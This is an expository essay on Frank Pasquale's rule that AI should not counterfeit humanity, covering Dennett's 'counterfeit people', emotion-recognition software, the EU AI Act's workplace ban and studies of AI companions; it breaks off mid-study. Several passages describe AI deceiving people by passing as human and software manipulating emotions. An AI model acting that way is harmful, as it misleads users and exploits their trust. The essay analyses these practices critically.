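# Frank Pasquale's rule that AI should not counterfeit humanity

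## What Pasquale's second law says and how he argues for it

Frank Pasquale is an American law professor, now at Cornell University, who writes about the power that companies and governments gain from algorithms. His 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics* proposes four rules for robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The second rule is that they "should not counterfeit humanity".

Pasquale took the form from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. In the 1942 story "Runaround", Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law. And it must protect its own existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the other two. Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the book, answers with four of his own:

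1. Robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them.
2. They should not counterfeit humanity.
3. They should not intensify zero-sum arms races, in which rivals keep spending only to stay level with one another.
4. They must always show who created, controls and owns them.

Asimov wrote his laws for robots, and they soon fail when anyone tries to use them as law. In the case of an autonomous drone that could attack a terrorist cell, the first half of the first law forbids the attack, but the second half, on harm through inaction, seems to demand it. Pasquale (2024), in *Las nuevas leyes de la robótica*, the Spanish edition of the book, uses this example to explain why he addresses the people who build robots instead. He admits that his rules are vaguer than Asimov's. He follows the example of legislatures, which cannot foresee every case and so pass broadly worded statutes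 and leave the detail to agencies that know the field. His approach had a precedent in an older set of robotics principles, reprinted in *M5 Readings*, that dismisses Asimov's rules because they "simply don't work in practice".

Asimov also took for granted that robots could look like people, which Pasquale wants to prevent. Asimov's story "Evidence" is about a politician who struggles to show that he is not a robot. In an interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, which Brooklyn Law School published in 2021, Pasquale said that "we generally shouldn't have robots that look like persons".

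### Why people should know

In the book, Pasquale begins his case for the second law by asking whether people want to live in a world where they cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. He thinks they do not. He argues that people owe respect and concern to another human being whose voice they hear or whose face they see, but not to a machine. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person therefore gives it patience and goodwill that she would have kept for people, and the company behind the chatbot benefits. Pasquale calls this unfair as well as deceptive, because the company gets credit for taking a personal interest in her when nobody has.

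His example is Google's telephone assistant, which booked appointments in a synthetic voice and added an "um" or an "eh" to its sentences. He argues that these hesitations make one of the world's most powerful companies sound like a slightly unsure caller, and make a robocall sound like a human inquiry. In *Le nuove leggi della robotica*, an Italian interview (Numerico, 2020), he also complains that the machines could make three hundred calls in the time a person needs for one call to a restaurant, so everyone else would wait longer for a table. That worry is fair but has little to do with counterfeiting, because three hundred calls from machines that announced themselves would cause the same delay.

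The second argument is about scale. In a 2020 interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine Commonweal, Pasquale said that people who don't know what they are facing risk being manipulated by "dozens, thousands, or millions of replicants", which programmers with rich backers can deploy. He had in mind websites such as This Person Does Not Exist, which generate photographs of people who don't exist. An operator can use the faces as profile pictures for large numbers of social media accounts and have a text generator, such as GPT-3, which was new that year, write the posts to fake widespread enthusiasm or rage. The same accounts can flood a hashtag such as #BlackLivesMatter until the people who use it can no longer find each other.

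Here the victims include people who never interact with a bot. They see what looks like a crowd and adjust their view of what others believe. Labels would remove most of this influence, since a thousand accounts marked "machine" do not look like public opinion. Labels would help less when bots flood a hashtag, because the harm there comes from the volume of posts.

### The comparison with counterfeit money

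Pasquale's best-known argument compares machines that mimic people to counterfeit money. "When the counterfeiting of money reaches a critical mass, genuine currency loses value," he told Joseph. He expects much the same to happen to human relationships in societies that let machines freely mimic people's emotions, speech and appearance.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere reply from another person is worth 10 to the reader and a machine's imitation is worth 0. If three replies in ten are imitations and nobody can tell which, the reader should value any reply at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Each sincere writer's reply is then valued at 3 less, though the writer has done nothing differently. The holder of a genuine banknote loses in the same way when shopkeepers begin to distrust all banknotes of that issue.

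If the imitations are labelled and nothing else changes, the reader values the three labelled replies at 0 and the other seven at their full 10. There are as many machine replies as before, but the reader no longer discounts the human ones, because the discount came from doubt about which replies were human.

The sum also shows that a "critical mass" needs a further assumption. On these numbers, the loss begins with the first fake and grows in proportion to the share of fakes. A tipping point appears only if sincere people react. For example, if they write only when readers will value a reply at 8 or more, they carry on as long as fakes make up no more than one in five. Past that point they stop, the share of fakes jumps, and the value of a reply drops towards nothing. Pasquale may mean something like this, though he leaves the mechanism open.

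In the interview with Numerico, he uses the analogy differently, saying that counterfeiting communication, affection and emotional expression drains them of meaning by causing inflation. This could in principle apply to labelled imitations too, since the harm now comes from abundance. But play money is abundant and causes no inflation, because no shop accepts it. For labelled affection to reduce the value of human affection, people would have to accept it as at least a partial substitute, so that someone who gets all the encouragement she wants from a chatbot has less use for a friend's. That may well happen to some people, but it is a claim about how users behave, and Pasquale gives it one sentence. In its main form, the analogy supports requiring labels but nothing stronger.

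### Dennett's "counterfeit people"

Three years after Pasquale's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same comparison in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in The Atlantic, and drew much harsher conclusions from it. He argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls people's attention will control them. Counterfeit people would distract and confuse citizens and exploit their fears until they acquiesced to their own "subjugation". This is close to Pasquale's argument about wealthy interests. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist and noted that it was scathing about Google and OpenAI, unusual targets for a philosopher with many admirers in the AI community.

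Dennett wanted to ban both making counterfeit people and "passing" them, according to *Daniel C. Dennett, Melancholy* (2023), a blog post that summarizes and reproduces his essay. The law already treats forged banknotes this way. *Dennett on AI*, in Daily Nous, quotes his demand for "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables a watermark (a built-in signal that a product is machine-made) or passes on technology with the watermark removed. Companies would also be liable for any misuse of their products or of what those products generate. *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, in Philosophical Disquisitions, says he wanted the harshest punishments that morality permits, short of death. *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History*, in Splice Today, reports that he meant life in prison and complains that it was never clear for what.

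A penalty for removing a watermark makes sense only if systems that keep theirs may stay on the market. So the most natural interpretation is that Dennett wants to criminalize concealment, and that a chatbot that reliably shows that it is an AI would not be a counterfeit person, however charming it was.

Dennett's theory of mind, the intentional stance, holds roughly that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it will do. A reader of Daily Nous asked what he could then say to someone who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Dennett can still point to the damage to trust and consent, but he has more trouble explaining what makes these people counterfeit. Pasquale has an answer, because he thinks only creatures with bodies have feelings. He also favors broad statutes and expert regulators, whereas Dennett favors prison sentences.

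### Care, classmates and humanoid bodies

Pasquale's remaining arguments apply even when no one is fooled. He gave the shortest in the interview with Joseph, in response to advertisements for "caring" robots: "Care is only care if it can be abandoned". A nurse who sits with a patient could have gone home, so her staying shows the patient that she chose to be there, whereas a robot stays because it is programmed to. Pasquale concludes that the robot only simulates care.

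The freedom to leave is at best one condition for care among several, since a robot that walked out at random would not care any more than one that stayed. But unlike the currency analogy, this argument is not answered by labeling the robot, because the care is no more real when the patient knows that the nurse is a machine. The argument does not establish that she is worse off. Pasquale grants that the robot may "soothe or distract" her, but calls the exchange potentially anti-social because it takes the place of company.

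He makes a similar argument about robot dogs. Sony's Aibo will never bite a stranger, run up a vet's bill, shed or die, and its owner may say that it is a dog because it makes her feel as good as a dog would. Pasquale accepts that the robot is more efficient but denies that this makes it a dog. He objects that the owner, though nobody has deceived her, measures another being wholly by its effect on herself, which he calls solipsism and narcissism. He adds that the stakes are higher when the thing replaced is an animal rather than a machine.

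Pasquale makes the argument more concrete with examples involving children. The Dragonbot is a plush dragon run by a mobile phone. A child can talk to it, leave it in a closet for days or pull the phone out without harm, because she understands it as a toy. Pasquale likes the Dragonbot, but he asks Joseph to imagine a mechanical classmate instead. Until now, every classmate has had needs, fears and a body much like the child's own. A classmate who is ignored may be hurt, and children learn to care about others partly by finding this out. A robot could also act hurt, but its makers could equally have programmed it not to mind, which no one can do to a child. Pasquale therefore calls empathy for the robot "misdirected".

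As the Dragonbot example shows, Pasquale objects to putting a machine into the role of an equal. A doll has never held that role, so the objection that children have always practised on dolls does not fully answer him. But he bases his claim on reflection and cites no study of children who grew up with robots, so how much regard for others they would fail to learn is a guess.

The same concern with roles explains Pasquale's view of humanoid machines in public institutions. He argues that hospitals, schools, police stations and even factories would gain little from software with a human-looking body and could lose a great deal. In the Brooklyn Law School interview, he describes a robot that rolls into a waiting room outside intensive care, tells a family that the patient has a 95% chance of dying within ten days, and asks whether they would like to explore ending treatment. The prediction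 may be useful, but he finds it intolerable that no person delivers it.

Selinger answered with a real case from 2019, in which a remote doctor told a hospital patient through a screen that he did not have long to live. Some headlines blamed a robot, though none was involved. Selinger thought the problem was that the patient had never agreed to hear such news that way. The case counts against a simple version of Pasquale's example, since a person can also fail at human connection.

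In the book, Pasquale also argues that to build lifelike androids, engineers would first have to put people under mass surveillance to learn what to copy, and then build robots that trick people or lead them to treat machines as equals. A race to replicate humans could also easily lead to replacing them, which connects the second law to the first.

### A narrow and a broad reading

Pasquale makes two kinds of argument for his second law, and they support different rules. On a narrow reading, the law forbids only misleading people about whether they are dealing with a machine. On a broad reading, it also forbids simulating certain human qualities, such as feeling or care, even when users know they are dealing with a machine. The labels are not Pasquale's, and he has said things that fit each reading.

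When Joseph asked whether the laws would take the fun out of robots, Pasquale gave an answer that supports the narrow reading. He said people can have plenty of robot services and entertainment, as long as they know that robots perform them: "It's only the fakery that I want to stop." He similarly told Alloatti, in *Human vs Artificial* (2023), that "AI should not be deceiving". When she pointed out that people treat even labelled machines as human, he suggested ways to "break the spell", such as designs that resemble animals more than people, notices that users feel as well as read, and repeated reminders that they are talking to a machine. Lincoln Cannon, in *What Robots Can Do* (2020), also reads the second law this way, as a rule to keep human and machine intelligence easy to tell apart.

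The usual evidence for the broad reading is another remark to Joseph, that the book proposes "bans on AI and robotics that counterfeit certain human qualities". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Pasquale mentions the bans as one example of "limits on deceptive mimicry". A defender of the narrow reading can therefore say that the bans, too, cover only deception.

Pasquale supports the rule better in the book, where he draws an essential distinction between humanizing technology and counterfeiting characteristics that belong to humans, and asks whether it might be best never to build humanoids that pass for people. He also names affective computing, software that analyses and simulates emotion, as a field that works to blur the line. He told Selinger that research programs that aim to make people believe a robot has human emotions and sensations are "fundamentally dishonest", since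 feelings are "grounded in embodiment". A user who knows she is talking to a machine can still be fooled into thinking it has feelings.

The fourth law also suggests that the second law requires more than disclosing that a machine is a machine. The fourth law requires that a machine always show who made, controls and owns it, which more or less discloses that already. If the second law required only the same disclosure, it would add little.

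But Pasquale himself limits the broad reading. He writes in the book that some people may prefer robot substitutes in their private lives, and that the law should respect their autonomy in intimate matters. He calls it madness for a society to promote such replacement at work and in the public sphere. His later remarks sound sterner but are consistent with this position. Zafra (2024), in *Necesitamos una inteligencia artificial al servicio de los humanos*, records him warning against artificial friends and chatbot spouses or lovers, but his remedy there is to develop people's moral intuitions so that such things do not attract them. The narrow reading seems closest to what he would have the law demand everywhere, while the broad one describes what he would keep out of classrooms and hospital wards and hopes people will turn down at home.

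### Is the artificial worse?

In the interview with Joseph, Pasquale raises the objection that the copy might be better than the original. He borrows it from John Stuart Mill, who observed that digging, building and wearing clothes all violate the command to follow nature, and that the arts of life would be pointless if they did not improve on nature. A modern follower of Mill could welcome a machine that listens more patiently than any friend.

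Pasquale replies that the answer depends on what counts as an improvement, and that people can discuss this usefully only if they share some experience and perception. His example is punishment. An AI could be programmed to subtract a thousand points from the score of any future action that resembles the offence, but it would feel no regret, remorse or pain, because these depend on having a body. Likewise, an AI judge could hand down sentences but would not understand what they do to a person.

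The reply works well for judges, whose authority depends on their understanding what they impose. It is less convincing for the patient listener. People must settle among themselves what counts as better, but they can still decide that a machine is better for some purposes, which is all Mill's follower needs. The appeal to the body does have the merit of not making humanity depend on the use of technology. Pasquale told Numerico that he prefers it for this reason, since a person with severe dementia who can no longer operate anything remains fully human.

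Numerico also reminded Pasquale that AI was founded with the aim of imitating humans. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine succeeds if it convinces judges who know nothing about programming that it is human. Pasquale acknowledged the test's place in the history of AI but said people are still free to reject the idea that devices should emulate human beings well.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reached a similar view from an engineering perspective. In his review of the book, *Humanizing Automation* (2021), he writes approvingly that the second law "directly attacks" the work of those who develop humanlike social robots. He says humanoid devices had been "consistent failures in the marketplace", partly because copying human movement is a poor way to get things done, much as flapping wings are a poor way to fly an airplane. Pasquale does not want to depend on this commercial record,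 which could change. He writes in the book that the distress caused by failed imitations is more than a by-product of imperfect technology, and he told the podcast Money on the Left, in *New Laws of Robotics with Frank Pasquale*, that the robot should not even be an ideal. Shneiderman's criticism is that the closing chapters are too soft on enforcement. He wanted to know which government agencies would act against the technology companies, and with what deadlines and penalties.

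## Pasquale's case against software that reads and steers emotions

Pasquale is more specific about enforcement when he writes about affective computing, the field that tries to read, predict, stimulate and simulate emotion. He names uses that governments could forbid and conditions they could set. His objections also go beyond the second law. He objects to chatbots that counterfeit a feeling by displaying sympathy, but also to cameras that grade workers' enthusiasm, which don't counterfeit anything.

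The engineer Rosalind Picard pioneered affective computing at the MIT Media Lab in the 1990s. In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, she defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences" emotions. She argued that emotion plays a part in intelligent decisions, and that a computer that ignores emotion cannot sense what matters to its user. On this view, a tutoring program is a better tutor if it notices a student's frustration and slows down. Her definition included deliberate influence, which Pasquale would later call manipulation.

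### From a recording to a score

An emotion-reading system starts with a recording of a face or voice, a piece of writing, or sensor readings. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists what vendors say they can use: tiny facial movements, tone of voice, posture, gait, brain activity, and heart rate, breathing and skin response measured by headbands and chest straps. Software turns the input into numbers, such as the position of the corners of the mouth or the pitch of the voice. For text, the numbers represent words and their order. A model trained on examples people have labelled "angry" or "happy" then gives a probability for each label.

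A developer can produce an "engagement score" by deciding which labels and movements count as engagement, giving each a weight, and adding them up over a minute or a whole shift. In a patent application, Affectiva, a company Picard co-founded, described generating such a score from faces.

The people who label the examples usually record how a face looks to a stranger, and those who set the weights decide what an engaged person should look like. Neither group measures what anyone feels, so Pasquale replaces the usual term "emotion recognition" with "emotion attribution" in a chapter of Ponce Del Castillo's *Artificial intelligence, labour and society* (2024), a volume from the European Trade Union Institute. The usual term suggests facial recognition, where there is a plain fact about who the person is, whereas a person may dispute an emotion attributed to her.

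### How scores become social facts

Pasquale's essay *More Than a Feeling*, in the magazine Real Life, argues that these scores matter whether or not they are right. Software may label a customer "angry" by mistake, or because the label suits somebody. Once the label is in a database, managers and officials act on it, and it becomes what he calls a social fact. Similarly, a mistaken credit score can still lead a bank to refuse a loan.

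He also claims that the scores change the people they describe, because people learn to display whatever emotions a machine rewards. He concedes that everyone adjusts their expressions to influence other people. But he argues that a machine is easier to game because it relies on fewer cues than a person does, and that a single design applied to a whole population has far more effect than a single conversation. He calls affective computing "just as much an engine as a camera", because it changes the social life it is supposed to record.

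His most alarming example is the "obedience score". If most people began to approach officers with extreme deference after several widely publicized police killings, a developer could treat this behavior as normal and build software that scores suspects on how obedient they seem. Someone who behaved as most people did a few years earlier would then get a low score, and Pasquale thinks this could put her at greater risk of violence.

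He calls the danger a "spiral of servility", after Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence", in which people who think others disagree with them keep quiet and so make their own view look rarer than it is. He leaves implicit the step that would make it a true spiral, in which people become more deferential to avoid low scores and developers then update the software with the new behavior. The example is hypothetical, and he names no police force that uses such a score.

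The two claims also depend on different conditions. A score becomes a social fact as soon as someone with power relies on it. It trains people only if they know what raises their score and have a reason to raise it. A call center agent who can see her score on the screen will probably change her expression to improve it, while a shopper who walks past a hidden camera will not.

### Four objections to emotion software at work

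In the 2024 chapter, Pasquale discusses workplaces. He sorts the problems with the software by whether it attributes emotions to people or tries to produce them, and by whether it fails or succeeds.

| | If the software fails | If it works too well |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing emotions | Misrecognition | Invasion of privacy |
| Manipulating emotions | Alienation | Modulation |

"Modulation" here means steering people's feelings so effectively that it amounts to undue influence.

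Hypothetical call center software can fall into all four cells. It listens to agents, scores their warmth and engagement, and sends them encouraging messages. It misrecognizes an agent with a naturally flat voice when it gives her a low score on a day she is working well. On another day it correctly detects that she is anxious, and her supervisor learns something she had chosen to keep to herself. On privacy, Pasquale follows the law professor Jennifer Bard, who compares detected emotions to thoughts, beliefs or aspects of the body, all of which many legal systems already protect.

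The messages can also go wrong in two ways. If the agent finds them hollow, an app has taken the place of a colleague or supervisor. Pasquale calls this alienation a "relation of relationlessness", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi. If the messages work, she is proud when her score rises and ashamed when it falls, and she skips her break to raise it again. Pasquale expects modulation at work to be subtle in this way, with apps that pose as friends and turn tasks into games. He also fears harsher uses, such as software that pushes workers' vague unease towards fear while they try to form a union.

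Some of Pasquale's case is speculative. He suggests that alienation at work could feed the discontent that authoritarian politicians exploit, but he offers no evidence for the steps that would lead there from an annoying app. The link between reading emotions and steering them is stronger, because a system that detects a worker's mood can adjust its messages to it. Pasquale made this connection when he praised the Institute for the Future of Work's *Data on our minds* for its insights into "workplace surveillance powering affective manipulation".

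The table has no cell for software that works and does no harm. That would be a serious fault if Pasquale meant the table to cover every use of affective computing, but he is writing about employers. Whether an accurate reading invades privacy depends on who receives it. If only the agent saw her anxiety score and she could switch the messages off, her supervisor would learn nothing and gain no power over her. Pasquale doubts that employers will often buy software on those terms. He expects that far too many workplaces will use these systems more to shape employees than to serve them.

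### What better accuracy would answer

The misrecognition objection depends more than the others on how good the software is, but even a fairly good test raises many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers are disengaged, and a test is right 80% of the time for both disengaged and engaged workers. It correctly flags 40 of the 50, but it also flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 flagged workers, about 17%, are disengaged. The test would have to be right 95% of the time for half of its flags to be correct.

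Pasquale's main evidence that faces are poor guides to feelings is a 2019 review, *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined more than a thousand studies to see whether the expressions people associate with six emotions accompany them. People scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that equates scowling with anger would therefore miss most anger and find it where there was none. The review is strong evidence against reading emotions from a face alone, but it is less relevant to systems that combine the face with the voice, the words and the situation.

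On bias, Pasquale cites Lauren Rhue's 2018 paper *Racial influence on automated perceptions of emotions*. Rhue ran about 400 photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature. The results do not measure how biased current models are.

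Models have since become much better at naming expressions. *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions* (Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have overtaken. GPT-4o and Gemini matched or exceeded human performance, though the models often misread fear. But the photographs showed actors posing, so a correct answer named the expression an actor had tried to make. Barrett and her colleagues had asked whether expressions reveal what people feel.

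In *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (2026), the philosopher Alexandra Prégent considers what would follow if the software could reliably detect feelings. Prégent argues that social life depends on people being partly unreadable. Someone may apologize sincerely while still feeling irritated and intend to get over it. If a device shows the other person the word "irritation", the apology may fail. A doctor who hides her worry to reassure a patient would have the same problem. Prégent concludes that accuracy does not straightforwardly justify such systems and may sometimes be a reason to restrict them.

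Her argument rests on thought experiments, and people might adapt. If everyone learned that sincere apologies often come with some irritation, detecting the irritation would do less damage. But adapting is harder in the doctor's case, because a frightened patient who sees that her doctor is worried has learned what the doctor wanted to spare her.

Better accuracy would therefore answer only the objection about misrecognition, and only if the software read feelings as well as expressions correctly, and did so equally well across races. It would worsen the invasion of privacy. It might reduce alienation by making the agent's messages less clumsy, but software that could detect exactly when she felt guilty would also be better at getting her to skip her break.

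### Whether the software should be fixed

When critics complain about bias, defenders of affective computing have a practical reply, which Pasquale sums up as "Help us fix it". Developers can collect more varied training data, compare error rates between groups, and invite people from those groups to help with the design. Pasquale compares some of these appeals to Tom Sawyer getting other children to paint his fence, because researchers are asking critics to repair their systems for free. He considers other appeals sincere and accepts that they may prevent some of the worst abuses in policing and hiring.

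His deeper objection is to the idea that engineers can measure emotion and then improve the measurement. Marvin Minsky, a colleague of Picard's at MIT, hoped to break emotions down into simpler parts, much as physics had explained heat and sound. Pasquale thinks this misses what feelings are for. A feeling can lead someone to reflect on her situation and talk about it, and what an expression means depends on the setting. A sneer on a dinner date means something different from a sneer during an armed robbery. Even if an engineer removed all racial bias from an engagement score, managers would still be using it to decide how workers ought to look.

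The defenders have a stronger case for particular uses. A device that detects when a driver is falling asleep can prevent a crash, and one that detects distress could alert a nurse to a patient who cannot speak. Pasquale's essay answers this only in part. He describes a program under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, in which remote workers speak to elderly people through animated cats and dogs. He grants that people may welcome such comforts but still calls them manipulative. Cuteness can be a way of treating an adult like a child, and using an avatar suggests that she is not important enough for anyone to deal with in person. These may be good reasons to dislike the avatars, but they hardly apply to the driver's alarm, which is not designed to charm anyone.

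Pasquale gives a better answer in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023), written with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a legal scholar at Leiden University. They propose that governments treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Their example is research that found signs of Parkinson's disease in how people moved a computer mouse. A regulator could license health care providers to draw this inference for early diagnosis and forbid it to anyone who planned to discriminate against people who show these signs. By the same reasoning, a hospital might get a license for a distress monitor when a call center could not, although Malgieri and Pasquale do not discuss such a case.

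Malgieri and Pasquale briefly criticize the European Commission's draft of the AI Act for classing software that detects emotions, and chatbots that affect them, as "limited risk", so that nobody would have to assess the software before it went on sale. Wolters Kluwer points out that the draft treated emotion recognition by police and border authorities as high-risk, so the criticism was a little too broad. Licensing also suits Pasquale's wider case better than a test of accuracy would, since a regulator could find a system accurate and still refuse it as inappropriate. But licensing would take a well-staffed regulator. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices and using license fees to help pay for the work.

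The 2024 chapter adds four remedies for workplaces. Pasquale wants extensive transparency about the data and algorithms, because the same system may judge people in many parts of the economy. He suggests that states forbid emotion attribution in hiring or set strict conditions for it. He also says that employers should have to consult and negotiate with workers before buying a system, and that workers should have some protections they cannot sign away.

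Transparency alone would do little for the call center agent, who could know exactly how the software detects her anxiety and still be unable to hide it. Protections that she cannot waive would help more, because she may agree to almost anything if her job depends on it. Employers who don't monitor their workers may also fear losing ground to those who do, and Pasquale wants fixed rules to prevent this kind of race to the bottom.

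### The European ban

In one respect, the European Union has gone further than Pasquale asked in his chapter. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies from recruitment to dismissal, even if the worker consents. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it.

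The reasons for the ban overlap with Pasquale's. The Act's preamble cites the systems' limited reliability, specificity and generalizability, all three of which are among the criteria Barrett and her colleagues used in their review. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies as the main reason for the ban. More accurate software would weaken the scientific case for the ban but would not change the imbalance of power.

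The Commission's guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. An employer may not monitor stress or burnout to promote general well-being, and "safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so an alarm for drowsy drivers or pilots needs no exception.

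The largest gap in the ban is text analysis, because the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. Such data includes faces, voices and, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, keystrokes, but not written text. A call center therefore may not score the feelings in an agent's voice, but Article 5(1)(f) does not stop it from scoring those in her typed messages. An employer who transcribed her calls and analyzed only the words could argue that this was also text analysis.

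The ban also doesn't cover customers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call center, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions as long as it does not track its staff in the process. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But the EU has postponed the deadline for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling*.

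Article 5(1)(f) also covers only the attribution of emotions, so an app that flatters or shames workers without reading their faces or voices does not breach it. Another part of Article 5 does forbid some manipulation that causes significant harm. The ban does not stop police from reading suspects' emotions either, and policing is the setting of Pasquale's obedience score. Rinaldi (2027), in *Security, Affective Computing, and the Protection of the Free Mind*, argues that the Act's exemptions for security and policing let such surveillance spread from exceptional cases into routine government.

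Companies that breach the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. Enforcement has been slow to start. Denmark's digital agency did not announce the end of its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry, until September 2026 (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). An older case under data protection law went further. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority penalized Budapest Bank for using AI to analyze emotions in people's voices and ordered it to stop, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That decision protected customers as well as employees.

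## The case for AI companions and what studies of users have found

The European ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, but not an app that someone installs at home for company. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of teenagers in the United States use AI companions at least a few times a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of 2,028 British adults surveyed had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did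 so daily. Most used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and few used an app built for companionship.

### Comfort for people who have nobody

The best-known defence of AI companions is *In praise of empathic AI*, published in February 2024 by the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. They set aside whether a machine can feel empathy and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them. They argue that if more people felt heard and cared for, more people would flourish.

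They give several reasons to think a machine can do this. People tell a chatbot things they would hide from a person, because they worry less about being judged. Users need not believe the sympathy is real, just as a television viewer can care about a character she knows is invented. People also get tired of listening, avoid strangers' troubles and favor their own group. ChatGPT did none of these things when the four tried it out, though trials of one chatbot are thin evidence. They also cite a comparison in which health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as more empathic than doctors' answers, but they concede that the raters were not the people who needed comfort.

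Inzlicht (2024), in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, later explained that the paper was less a celebration of AI than a reply to critics he thought were wrong. Bloom (2025) went further in the New Yorker article *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, arguing that there is not enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener. Roughly half of Americans over sixty say they are lonely, and some of them have outlived everyone they were close to. He thinks that refusing to explore artificial company for such people can begin to look almost cruel. In a Nautilus interview, *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he describes an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits. She repeats herself, and people find her hard to talk to. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, and without it she would have no conversation at all.

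Following the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, Bloom treats loneliness as a signal like hunger. Its pain pushes people to call a friend, apologize or stop boring everyone with the same subject. He seriously worries about his own proposal because a companion that always acts fascinated removes both the pain and the pressure to change. He would therefore offer companions to people who cannot act on the signal, such as many who are old or cognitively impaired, and he fears what companions may do to the young.

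This makes his position narrower than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. It also fits current users poorly. The young people in Gallup's survey are the group he worries about, and about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

### Why companions are the hard case

The slogan of the app Replika is "the AI companion who cares". The slogan is acceptable on the narrow reading of Pasquale's second law, because it makes clear that users are dealing with an AI. On the broad reading, the words "who cares" are the problem.

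Defenders of AI companions accept the narrow reading of Pasquale's rule, which only requires disclosing that the AI is an AI. Inzlicht and his co-authors call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without telling people what it is. They and the companion industry would therefore have little to complain about in such a rule, but it would not address Pasquale's objection to simulated care.

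Knowing that a companion is software doesn't necessarily end a user's attachment to it either. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who says he knows that his companion is "an AI, a program, a machine", then worries about what will happen to her when he can no longer talk to her. He feels responsible for her even though he already knows what a label would disclose.

The Irish philosopher John Danaher denies that a display like Replika's has to be deceptive. In "Robot Betrayal" (2020), he argues that a robot deceives if it gives false information about the world or conceals something about itself, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps recording. But he resists calling it deception when a robot merely acts as if it had feelings. People judge whether others have feelings by how they behave, he argues, so if a robot consistently behaves the same way, its behavior should count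 as the same kind of evidence. In earlier work he argued that robots could be friends, and that these friendships could add to human ones.

Pasquale, who thinks feelings require a body, would reject Danaher's premise. Behavior is also weaker evidence of feeling in a chatbot than in a person, partly because nobody trained people to display it for profit. A chatbot's training on human writing is enough to explain its sympathetic sentences, even if it feels nothing. But the case for companions doesn't depend on Danaher's argument. Bloom recommends chatbots to lonely people even though he believes there is "nobody home" in them.

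### Pasquale's replies

Pasquale would argue that the comfort is not enough, because it can be manipulative even when it is welcome, a robot's company may replace human company, and the machine only simulates care.

Pasquale was writing about robots and avatars, so applying his replies to the chatbots in the following studies extends his argument. Researchers can test whether companions manipulate users, whether they displace people and whether users become dependent, but not whether simulated care is care. Dependence matters here because someone who finds it hard to leave is easier to manipulate.

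### How much loneliness a chatbot relieves

The most favorable evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, online participants spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. Both drops are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers generally call a small effect. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

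The experiment also included a chatbot that posed as a human. Among the 32 people who believed it, loneliness fell by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for those who knew they were talking to a machine. The groups are small, but people evidently did not have to be deceived to feel less lonely.

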